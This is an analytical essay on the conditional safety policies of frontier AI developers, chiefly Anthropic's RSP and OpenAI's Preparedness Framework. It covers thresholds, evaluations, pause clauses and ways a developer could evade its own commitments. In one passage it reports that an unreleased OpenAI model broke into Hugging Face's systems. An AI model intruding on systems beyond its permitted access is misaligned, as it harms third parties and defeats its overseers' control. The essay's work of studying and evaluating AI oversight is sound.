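# Conditional safety policies written by frontier AI developers: what kind of governance instrument they are

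## What a conditional safety policy contains and where the form came from

A conditional safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer ties safety measures, or a halt to its own work, to stated conditions. The developer commits that if a model becomes able to do a specified dangerous thing, it will have certain protections in place or will not go ahead. Most companies that write such policies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

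Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, although some laws now require them. Each company writes its own conditions, measures whether its models meet them, interprets the wording in doubtful cases and can change the text afterwards, so its promises may not bind it.

### One clause and its six parts

A conditional safety policy is largely a collection of if-then commitments. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a model reaches the highest level of hacking ability it defines, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet what it calls a Critical standard. This commitment fills a single cell of a table, but to apply it, OpenAI's staff need to know what the condition is, how to test for it, what safeguard it calls for, what to do if the safeguard is missing, who decides, and how the text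 may change. These six parts are scattered through the rest of the document.

The condition is a capability threshold, a level of some dangerous ability at which the commitment starts to apply. Under OpenAI's policy, a model has Critical cyber capability if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model at the next level down, High, removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. High capability makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while Critical capability opens a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the policy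 doesn't cover most everyday misuse of AI.

Developers check whether the condition has been met with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do it. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the condition may have been met. It can then order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats a one-off result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It decides whether the condition has been met by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by the scores alone.

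These tests stand in for experiments that nobody could safely run. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments, gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious amateur with a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal experiment would give one group of amateurs the model and another group only ordinary sources, and see who succeeded. Researchers can instead set people comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel and note where the advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were far simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology that are easier than the real task. A model that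 fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be, so some developers leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

The third part is the safeguard, which can be any measure that lowers the risk from a model. The developer can limit what users obtain by training the model to refuse, filtering and monitoring requests, or giving access only to people it has vetted. It can also protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the refusals. OpenAI lists both kinds of safeguard for High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, listed none for Critical capability, but OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models reached that level. Until it specifies those safeguards, the default under the clause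 is a halt.

That blank began to matter in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

When the safeguard is missing, the fallback applies. The developer must halt development of a model with Critical capability and may not release a model with High capability to customers. A clause with this effect is a pause clause, and how much it stops depends on which stages of a model's life it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, where the company trains and tests models in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, where its employees use them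 for practical work; and external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access. A pause clause that covers only external deployment still lets the developer train a dangerous model and use it internally. An unreleased model can cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's 2025 framework does restrict some internal deployment. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale.

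A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people are part of the organisation whose product is being assessed. OpenAI also amends the policy, and an amendment can remove a condition as well as sharpen one. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category, explaining each change.

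### Why the commitments take a conditional form

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, made the case for developers to promise something conditional, rather than simply promise to be careful or to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy. METR argued that a rule making further scaling depend on tests could be accepted both by people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and would like a moratorium, and by people who think it is too early to worry and that only more advanced systems will show what the threats are. Development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared, as the first group wants, and otherwise continue, as the second group wants.

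Karnofsky likewise writes that someone who expects the dangerous ability soon will see the commitment as a way to get important protections soon, while someone who expects it in the distant future, or never, will see it as an obligation to run some tests and little else.

Let *p* be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, *h* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, *c* the burden of those safeguards (including delay) and *e* the burden of testing. With perfect tests, the commitment is worth making when *p*(*h* − *c*) is greater than *e*. Someone who puts *p* at 50 per cent and someone who puts it at 1 per cent can both sign if *h* is well above *c* and *e* is small. If the tests raise a false alarm on a harmless model with probability *f*, they add an expected burden of (1 − *p*)*fc*, which is largest for the person who thinks *p* is tiny. If they miss a dangerous model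 with probability *m*, the benefit shrinks to *p*(1 − *m*)(*h* − *c*), and the person who thinks *p* is high sees the greater loss. So the two can disagree widely about *p*, but they need roughly similar views of *h* and *c*, and both have to trust the tests.

METR acknowledged this dependence. It made its claim subject to the evaluations being "sufficiently accurate", and warned that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. The compromise was also not quite as broad as it was first presented. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, and that perhaps no version of the framework is cautious enough for people who think the risk is huge and imminent. A month after publication, METR edited its post because some early readers worried that it would seem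 to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one.

Two other reasons do not depend on agreement between camps. One is that conditional policies help companies plan, because a company that has promised certain protections at a certain threshold knows what to build and roughly by when. Anthropic sorted its early safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Karnofsky quotes the company's statement that several teams had to sharply increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the third level in time. This is the most modest argument for conditional policies and perhaps the easiest to believe, since it holds even if the pause clause is never used.

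The other reason is that nobody in 2023 knew which evaluations a regulator should demand or how much protection was enough, and companies could try things out faster than legislatures. Karnofsky sketched a path in which voluntary policies would spread for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation could then build on whatever had proved workable, conceivably from about 2026. Neither he nor METR expected voluntary commitments to be enough. Both also suggested that a developer might include an exception for cases where less careful rivals press on, an early form of the competitor clause. Karnofsky limited the form to risks of discrete catastrophes that a developer can prevent in advance. He thought harms that build up through many small incidents are better handled by noticing and reacting to them.

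METR said a good policy should cover limits, evaluation, protections, response and accountability. The first four correspond, in order, to the condition, test, safeguard and fallback. Accountability covers the remaining two parts. METR asked that outsiders be able to check and criticise how a developer carries out its policy, and that the developer not change the text in a "rushed or opaque way".

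### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement that welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause clause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP. Under that clause, Anthropic would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. The British government put the idea on the programme of its AI Safety Summit that November.

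OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Under it, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, after taking safeguards into account. It could deploy a model only at medium or below, and could develop it further only at high or below. By September 2024 Google DeepMind also had a Frontier Safety Framework, built on what it calls Critical Capability Levels. Karnofsky noticed a difference in that first version. Google DeepMind named the levels and a range of possible safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each level to be made case by case. Its fallback was also looser. If safeguards were not ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

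Conditional safety policies became an international expectation in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The companies agreed to publish their policies by the next summit, in France in 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, to explain how they would stay within those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep it within them. Their home governments were to have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". The companies accepted a common structure but kept control of nearly every decision about its content.

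Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Compliance was uneven. METR's earlier index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists seven signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA. NVIDIA has since published a policy. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had produced a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

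METR's comparison of the twelve policies is the best available check on how far they share the parts described above. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the parts that could make a company stop. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so their documents are conditional safety policies only in a loose sense, and Cohere also has no conditions for halting deployment or development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine of METR's elements. METR counted only whether each element was present, so a vague threshold counts the same as an exact one.

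OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes extending the form. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This duty would apply before anyone had found a dangerous ability, reversing the usual order. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that two months later the company called for industry-wide thresholds and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. One reason OpenAI gave for wanting common rules was that its own pause in September had hurt it competitively.

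### Five policies compared

The table compares five policies across the six parts. The Anthropic row follows the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI row follows version 2 of its framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rows follow the policies that METR catalogued in December 2025.

| Policy | Condition | Test | Safeguard | Fallback | Who decides | Amendment |
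|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Known or novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | Company's own analysis, in Risk Reports every 3–6 months | Company plans, plus more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry | Delay, in two scenarios that depend on competitors | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board approves after consulting the trust; public changelog |
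| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Automated evaluations, then deep dives | Security controls and protection against misuse or misbehaviour, by level | No deployment (High); halt to development (Critical) | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Company updates; changelog |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Evaluations meant to draw out full capability | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Halt to deployment or development | Company, with oversight provisions | Company updates |
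| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological scenario | Assessment of the help the model gives towards the scenario | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Halt to development if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk | Company, with oversight provisions | Company updates |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use; loss of control | Mainly quantitative benchmarks | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Halt to deployment only | Company, with oversight provisions | Company updates |

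The policies vary a good deal in the left-hand columns but hardly at all in the two on the right. The companies disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to count, and xAI relies on benchmark scores, while Anthropic declines to fix its evaluations in advance. But each of the five companies makes the decision itself and can amend its own policy. Anthropic goes furthest towards dividing these powers, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, must approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the company's models adding little to the danger from other developers' models (their "marginal risk").

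Anthropic's fallback is also the one that has changed the most. METR made its count while version 2.2 of the RSP was in force, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July text commits the company to delay if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. Otherwise, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause.

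## What makes a published policy a commitment

A commitment has to rule something out. A developer commits itself to an action when it tells others that it will take the action if a stated condition holds, and when merely preferring something else at that point would not release it. An emergency might still excuse it. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider" a pause does not commit it to pausing, because it could strongly consider a pause, decide to continue, and still have done what it said.

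### Commitments, goals, forecasts and recommendations

Forecasts, intentions, public goals and recommendations can all look like commitments on the page. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what has gone wrong if the developer doesn't do what it described. It is a breach only if the statement was a commitment. A developer that wrongly forecasts its own conduct was mistaken, and one that drops a stated intention has changed its mind. If it misses a public goal, it earns a bad grade from the outsiders it invited to judge it. A recommendation concerns what developers in general ought to do, so a company that ignores its own advice may look hypocritical but hasn't broken its word.

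All five kinds appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Wording in RSP 3.4 | Class | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Commitment | Anthropic has breached its policy |
| "we will commission a third-party review" of procedure, about once a year | Commitment | Anthropic has breached its policy |
| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" for preventing misuse by people with basic training | Forecast | Anthropic was wrong |
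| "We will work toward a practice of seeking" public external review | Intention | Anthropic has changed its plans |
| Targets in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are "not hard commitments" | Public goal | Anthropic gets a poor grade |
| "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its AI won't carry out catastrophic sabotage | Recommendation | Anthropic has not taken its own advice |

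The words "we will" don't reliably signal a commitment, since they introduce both a firm duty to publish and a loose plan to work towards something. Anthropic's own labels are not much more reliable. It describes its safeguards for each threshold as plans it expects to achieve in the introduction to its policy, but calls them commitments in a footnote to the table that lists them.

Most of the firm wording in version 3.4 concerns procedure. Anthropic will publish reports, brief its trust and commission reviews. Its statements about how safe its models will be are mostly forecasts or recommendations, apart from two scenarios in which it promises to delay. The yearly outside review covers compliance with procedure, not "substantive outcomes". Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models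 capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 instead opens by describing "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

One item can involve both a goal and a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method was to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, judging by its own comparison with bounties it had run between April and September. Missing the goal would not have breached the RSP, but failing to report the miss would have, because Anthropic has committed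 itself to reporting whether it meets its goals.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that even the firmest sentences are commitments. He calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the text at any time. He grants that some "soft" commitments matter, including the regular Risk Reports and the requirement that particular people sign off on big advances. His objection is that a developer can word a sentence as a commitment even when nothing obliges the developer to keep it.

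### Promises, burnt bridges and hostages

A developer might be morally bound to follow the policy it publishes. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases the duty to keep a promise on what the promise leads the other person to expect. If I knowingly lead you to count on my doing something, and I know you want that assurance, you have a right to rely on me, and I must do it unless you release me or I have a good enough reason not to. On this account, a published policy binds a developer to the extent that the developer invited people to rely on it, and "a public commitment not to train or deploy" looks like an invitation. People do seem to have relied on it, since thezvi says the February 2026 rewrite broke promises on which many had based important decisions.

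The account doesn't fit a published policy well, though. Normally only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. A policy addressed to the world has no such recipient, and in practice the developer releases itself by amending the text. Anthropic also writes that it always intended the RSP to be "a living document". A reader who knew that had less right to rely on any particular clause, but perhaps still had some right to expect the company not to drop it just when it became inconvenient.

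In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a different kind of binding, showing that a party can gain by giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take seriously its threat to stand and fight. A commitment in this sense works because going back has become impossible or damaging, whether or not the speaker is sincere. A cynical developer has made such a commitment if it would lose a fortune by abandoning its policy, whereas an honest developer with nothing to lose has only its honesty to hold it to the policy. According to thezvi, the early AI Safety Levels had this function for outsiders, because Anthropic would have to do what it had agreed even when this hurt the company, or at least admit that it hadn't.

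Publishing a policy in itself makes it somewhat harder to abandon. The forecaster Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that a company that makes a public commitment knows the government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can bring outrage and official action. But he thinks companies can withdraw whenever they like with "minimal immediate repercussions", and perhaps none if nobody works to hold them to account.

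A party can discourage itself from backing out of a commitment by pledging something valuable that it would lose if it did. The economist Oliver Williamson called such a pledge a hostage in *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (1983). For example, a buyer that wants a supplier to build special equipment might post a bond, which the buyer forfeits if it cancels the order. Williamson noted that the holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it, so the best hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder.

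A developer's reputation is a poor hostage by this standard, because nobody in particular holds it and no rule settles when the developer has forfeited it. Williamson had in mind something much closer to a sum of money that a trustee would give away if an outside examiner found the promised safeguards missing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists costly choices that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered in his company's defence, including a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Such a large gift may be evidence about the giver, but once made, it costs the same whether or not the company later keeps its safety policy. It therefore isn't a hostage unless the company could still lose or recover something by its conduct.

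### Why a sincere developer may later prefer otherwise

Even a sincere developer may need to be bound to its policy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper about economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government wants nobody to build. It announces that it will not pay for flood defences. If people believe the announcement, they stay away. But if they build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect the houses, and people who foresee this build. The government could be sincere when it makes the announcement and still have good reason to abandon its plan once people have built. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

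A conditional safety policy can have the same structure. Let *b* be the value of the recruits, goodwill and perhaps patience from regulators that a developer gains when people believe its promise. Let *q* be the chance that a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and *G* what the developer would then gain by continuing instead of halting. Making the promise and keeping it is worth *b* − *qG* in advance. With invented figures of $50 million for *b*, 10 per cent for *q* and $300 million for *G*, the gain is $20 million, so the developer makes the promise and intends to keep it. If a model does reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer already has its $50 million and would give up $300 million by halting. It had allowed for this possibility at the start, and its values haven't changed.

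Many of the benefits come early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. The model also shows why a developer might want to bind itself in advance. If recruits and regulators can foresee that it will continue when its policy requires it to stop, they discount the promise, and the benefit *b* shrinks or disappears.

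A developer can also change course because it has learned something, and Anthropic gives a reason of this kind for its February rewrite. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. The argument may well be right. But an outsider would struggle to tell a developer that has reconsidered in good faith from one that has given in to temptation, because both publish the same amendment, and a developer finds the argument for continuing more attractive as *G* grows.

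### Promises that leave the choice open

Contract lawyers call a statement like "I will if I choose to" an illusory promise because it rules nothing out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) explains that words which make performance entirely optional are not a promise. This test depends on what the words mean, so it is useful for judging a safety policy whether or not a court would enforce it.

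The sentence about strongly considering a pause comes closest to failing this test. Any decision about a model would be consistent with it, as long as somebody had thought about pausing first. In the April 2026 changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic says that it "may consider pausing" even where its specific commitments do not apply, and describes the revision as mostly clarification.

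Other clauses leave less open. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company that believes it is well ahead must therefore wait, so the promise isn't illusory. The belief must be honest, as under the satisfaction clauses of ordinary contracts, but the company itself judges whether it has the lead. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but adds that it will not necessarily delay. Doing nothing would breach that clause, but almost any real effort would satisfy it.

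Statements outside the policy can have the same weakness. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is his own change of mind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. Anthropic's most recent conditional statement is a little firmer. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it finds the improvements insufficient in January. Anthropic still decides whether they are sufficient, but outsiders at least know which month to ask for its decision.

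The power to amend raises the same problem for the whole document. American courts often treat a promise as illusory if the person who made it can rewrite it at will and without notice. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Supreme Court of Texas upheld an arbitration scheme that an employer could change, partly because the employer had to give ten days' notice before ending it and could not apply amendments to disputes it already knew about. Anthropic's rule for amending the RSP has neither protection. The board must approve a change, but the company need only publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can take effect without advance notice.

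### An illustration: four ways out

Suppose a developer has promised to halt a training run if the model reaches a threshold before certain safeguards are ready. The safeguards are late, and the model has probably reached the threshold. Continuing the run would be worth *G* = $300 million to the developer. All figures in this example are invented.

The developer can escape the duty by openly breaching it and carrying on. It can also read the clause narrowly and conclude that it doesn't cover the current training run. It can amend the text before anyone declares that the condition has been met, or test so weakly that nobody ever declares it.

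The last three have milder counterparts in real policies. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", and thezvi says that developers have withheld some access from the evaluators they let in, partly to protect intellectual property. In July 2026, Anthropic amended its April promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. As for testing, Anthropic must obtain external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Otherwise, it must obtain a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. None of these cases shows bad faith, but a developer acting in bad faith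 could use similar means to avoid its commitments.

The expected cost of each way out is what the developer must spend to use it, plus the chance that outsiders notice and object multiplied by the loss if they do. In millions of dollars:

- Open breach costs nothing to arrange, but outsiders notice with probability 0.9 and the loss is then 1,000. The expected cost is 900.
- A narrow reading takes 20 of lawyers' and managers' time, with a 0.5 chance of a loss of 400. The expected cost is 220.
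- Amendment takes 20, and outsiders are certain to notice, but the loss is only 100 because the developer followed its own rules. The expected cost is 120.
- Weak testing takes 10, with a 0.2 chance of a loss of 900. The expected cost is 190.

The developer will choose the cheapest of the four, so the commitment holds only if *G* is less than its cost. Here *G* is $300 million and the lowest cost is $120 million, so the developer amends its policy, continues, and is $180 million better off than if it had halted.

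| Expected cost ($ million) | Starting case | Penalty for open breach doubled | Amendment made costly | All three quieter ways out made costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| Narrow reading | 220 | 220 | 220 | 380 |
| Amendment | 120 | 120 | 520 | 520 |
| Weak testing | 190 | 190 | 190 | 550 |
| Cheapest way out | 120 | 120 | 190 | 380 |
| Does the commitment hold when *G* is 300? | No | No | No | Yes |

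Doubling the penalty for open breach changes nothing, and neither would multiplying it by a hundred, because the developer was never going to openly breach the policy. Making the policy harder to amend, say by requiring long notice and an outsider's consent, leads the developer to use weak tests instead. The commitment holds only in the last column, where outside testers have also raised the chance of noticing a weak test to 0.6 and an outside interpreter has raised the chance of noticing a narrow reading to 0.9.

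So if a developer has never openly breached its policy, that is weak evidence that the policy binds it, because a developer with easier ways out would have the same record. Whether the commitment holds also depends on the size of *G*. With *G* at 100, it holds even in the starting case, so a policy can work for years while *G* is low and fail the first time *G* rises. The developer could also try to keep *G* down by preparing for a halt, for example by planning what its staff and computers would do in the meantime. In thezvi's view, version 3 of the RSP no longer has the mechanisms that were meant to keep Anthropic physically able to pause.

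The example treats the four costs as independent, which is too simple. If outsiders regarded an amendment made just before the developer reached a threshold as a disguised breach, a heavier penalty for breach would also raise the cost of that amendment. Not every amendment should be costly, because a developer that has found a better test ought to adopt it. The cost should fall on changes that relax the developer's obligations. Anthropic tries something like this for its Roadmap, saying it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

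### Values and staff as part of the cost

So far the analysis has counted only costs imposed by outsiders, as if the developer cared only about money. Its leaders may also care about safety for its own sake, and its staff may resign or protest if it goes ahead with a dangerous model. Suppose these considerations together are worth $200 million to the company. Every way out of the commitment then costs $200 million more. The cost of amendment rises from $120 million to $320 million, so the commitment holds at a *G* of $300 million with no increase in the costs imposed by outsiders.

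This depends on what people value. If they object to training an unsafe model, all four ways out become more costly. If they care mainly about the company's honesty, an open and properly approved amendment may not trouble them, in which case its cost stays at 120.

Anthropic offers the best case for taking a company's values seriously. In its filing for a stock market listing, it described itself as "a deeply values-driven organization" and listed losing key staff among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, for example by delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. On 30 November 2026 he went further and announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety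 measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presented these latest steps as voluntary, so a company can evidently stop some of its work without a clause that forces it to.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to values. thezvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Anthropic also has a commercial motive for caution, since it warns investors in its filing that a safety incident could damage its reputation and business. Amodei was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin, whose opposing list included version 3 of the RSP because it dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

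Staff can penalize a company for breaking its policy only if they know what is happening and can speak about it. Several of Anthropic's firmest commitments help with this. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the officer who runs the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. The July amendment on unredacted Risk Reports slightly weakens staff oversight, since it lets the company limit how many employees see the full evidence.

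Staff pressure can also fade. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance after employees protested against a military project called Maven. Wildeford recounts that the company later dismissed employees who protested against Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

Employees can have strong and lasting values and still not favour keeping a promise to halt. An employee who accepts Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could leave the world less safe will see an amendment that lets the company continue as the responsible choice. In a company full of such people, their values don't make the policy harder to amend and may well make it easier.

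## How the conditions are written

The wording of a condition limits how narrowly a developer can interpret it and how weakly the developer can test for it. Its drafters must choose how precise to make it, what quantity it refers to, how far short of the danger it takes effect, and what happens when nobody is sure whether a model has met it. In the best-known case so far, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a model in May 2025 because it was unsure whether the model needed them.

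### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the difference lies in when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, when it knows the facts. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to predict what a court will think and the court has to consider each case. Rules work better where the same situation comes up often, and standards where situations are rare or vary a lot.

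The first RSP relied heavily on rules. For models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic (2023) promised to keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and to limit knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it. World-class experts would try to get dangerous help from each model, and Anthropic expected them to spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject. Version 2, in October 2024, replaced much of this detail with required outcomes. Under version 2.2, for example, the safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Version 3 goes further and recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it had found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

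Kaplow's reasoning partly supports this change. A company reaches each new threshold only once, and in 2023 nobody knew what attacks on later models would look like, so a detailed list was likely to be wrong. Anthropic later decided that one early rule was too strict. It had planned to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, but it made this level of ability a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation.

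But Kaplow assumed that a court would decide what the standard requires. Under the RSP the company decides, and it has an interest in the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally judge the arguments.

A rule also makes small failures easy to see, whereas there is no comparable way to establish that an argument was slightly weaker than required. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The delay hardly mattered for safety, but anyone with the dates could tell that Anthropic had missed the deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the short deadline led to rushed tests.

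### What the condition measures

A condition can refer to a test score. In the first RSP, Anthropic listed five sample tasks for detecting dangerous autonomy, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. Examples included setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys and writing a worm that spreads across badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Evaluators could check this condition by running the tasks and counting the passes, but the score was only a stand-in for the danger. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and said it would replace any that a model had memorised from its training data.

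Most conditions now describe a real-world ability. Version 2.2 of the RSP set its main weapons threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is much closer to what people fear, but evaluators cannot determine from a score what "significantly" means.

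A drafter can make such a description more exact without turning it into a test. Until May 2026, the RSP's threshold for novel weapons also depended on whether a model could significantly help certain groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic now asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, give the number of specialists as perhaps hundreds, and set the baseline as a world with only the best AI of 2023. The fixed date matters because, if developers compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model adding much.

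A drafter could instead refer to expected harm, which is what people ultimately care about but is by far the hardest quantity to estimate. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends defining thresholds by absolute risk and suggests a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. To apply such a condition, a developer would have to estimate how capable the model was, how many people would attempt an attack, and how many of them its safeguards would stop.

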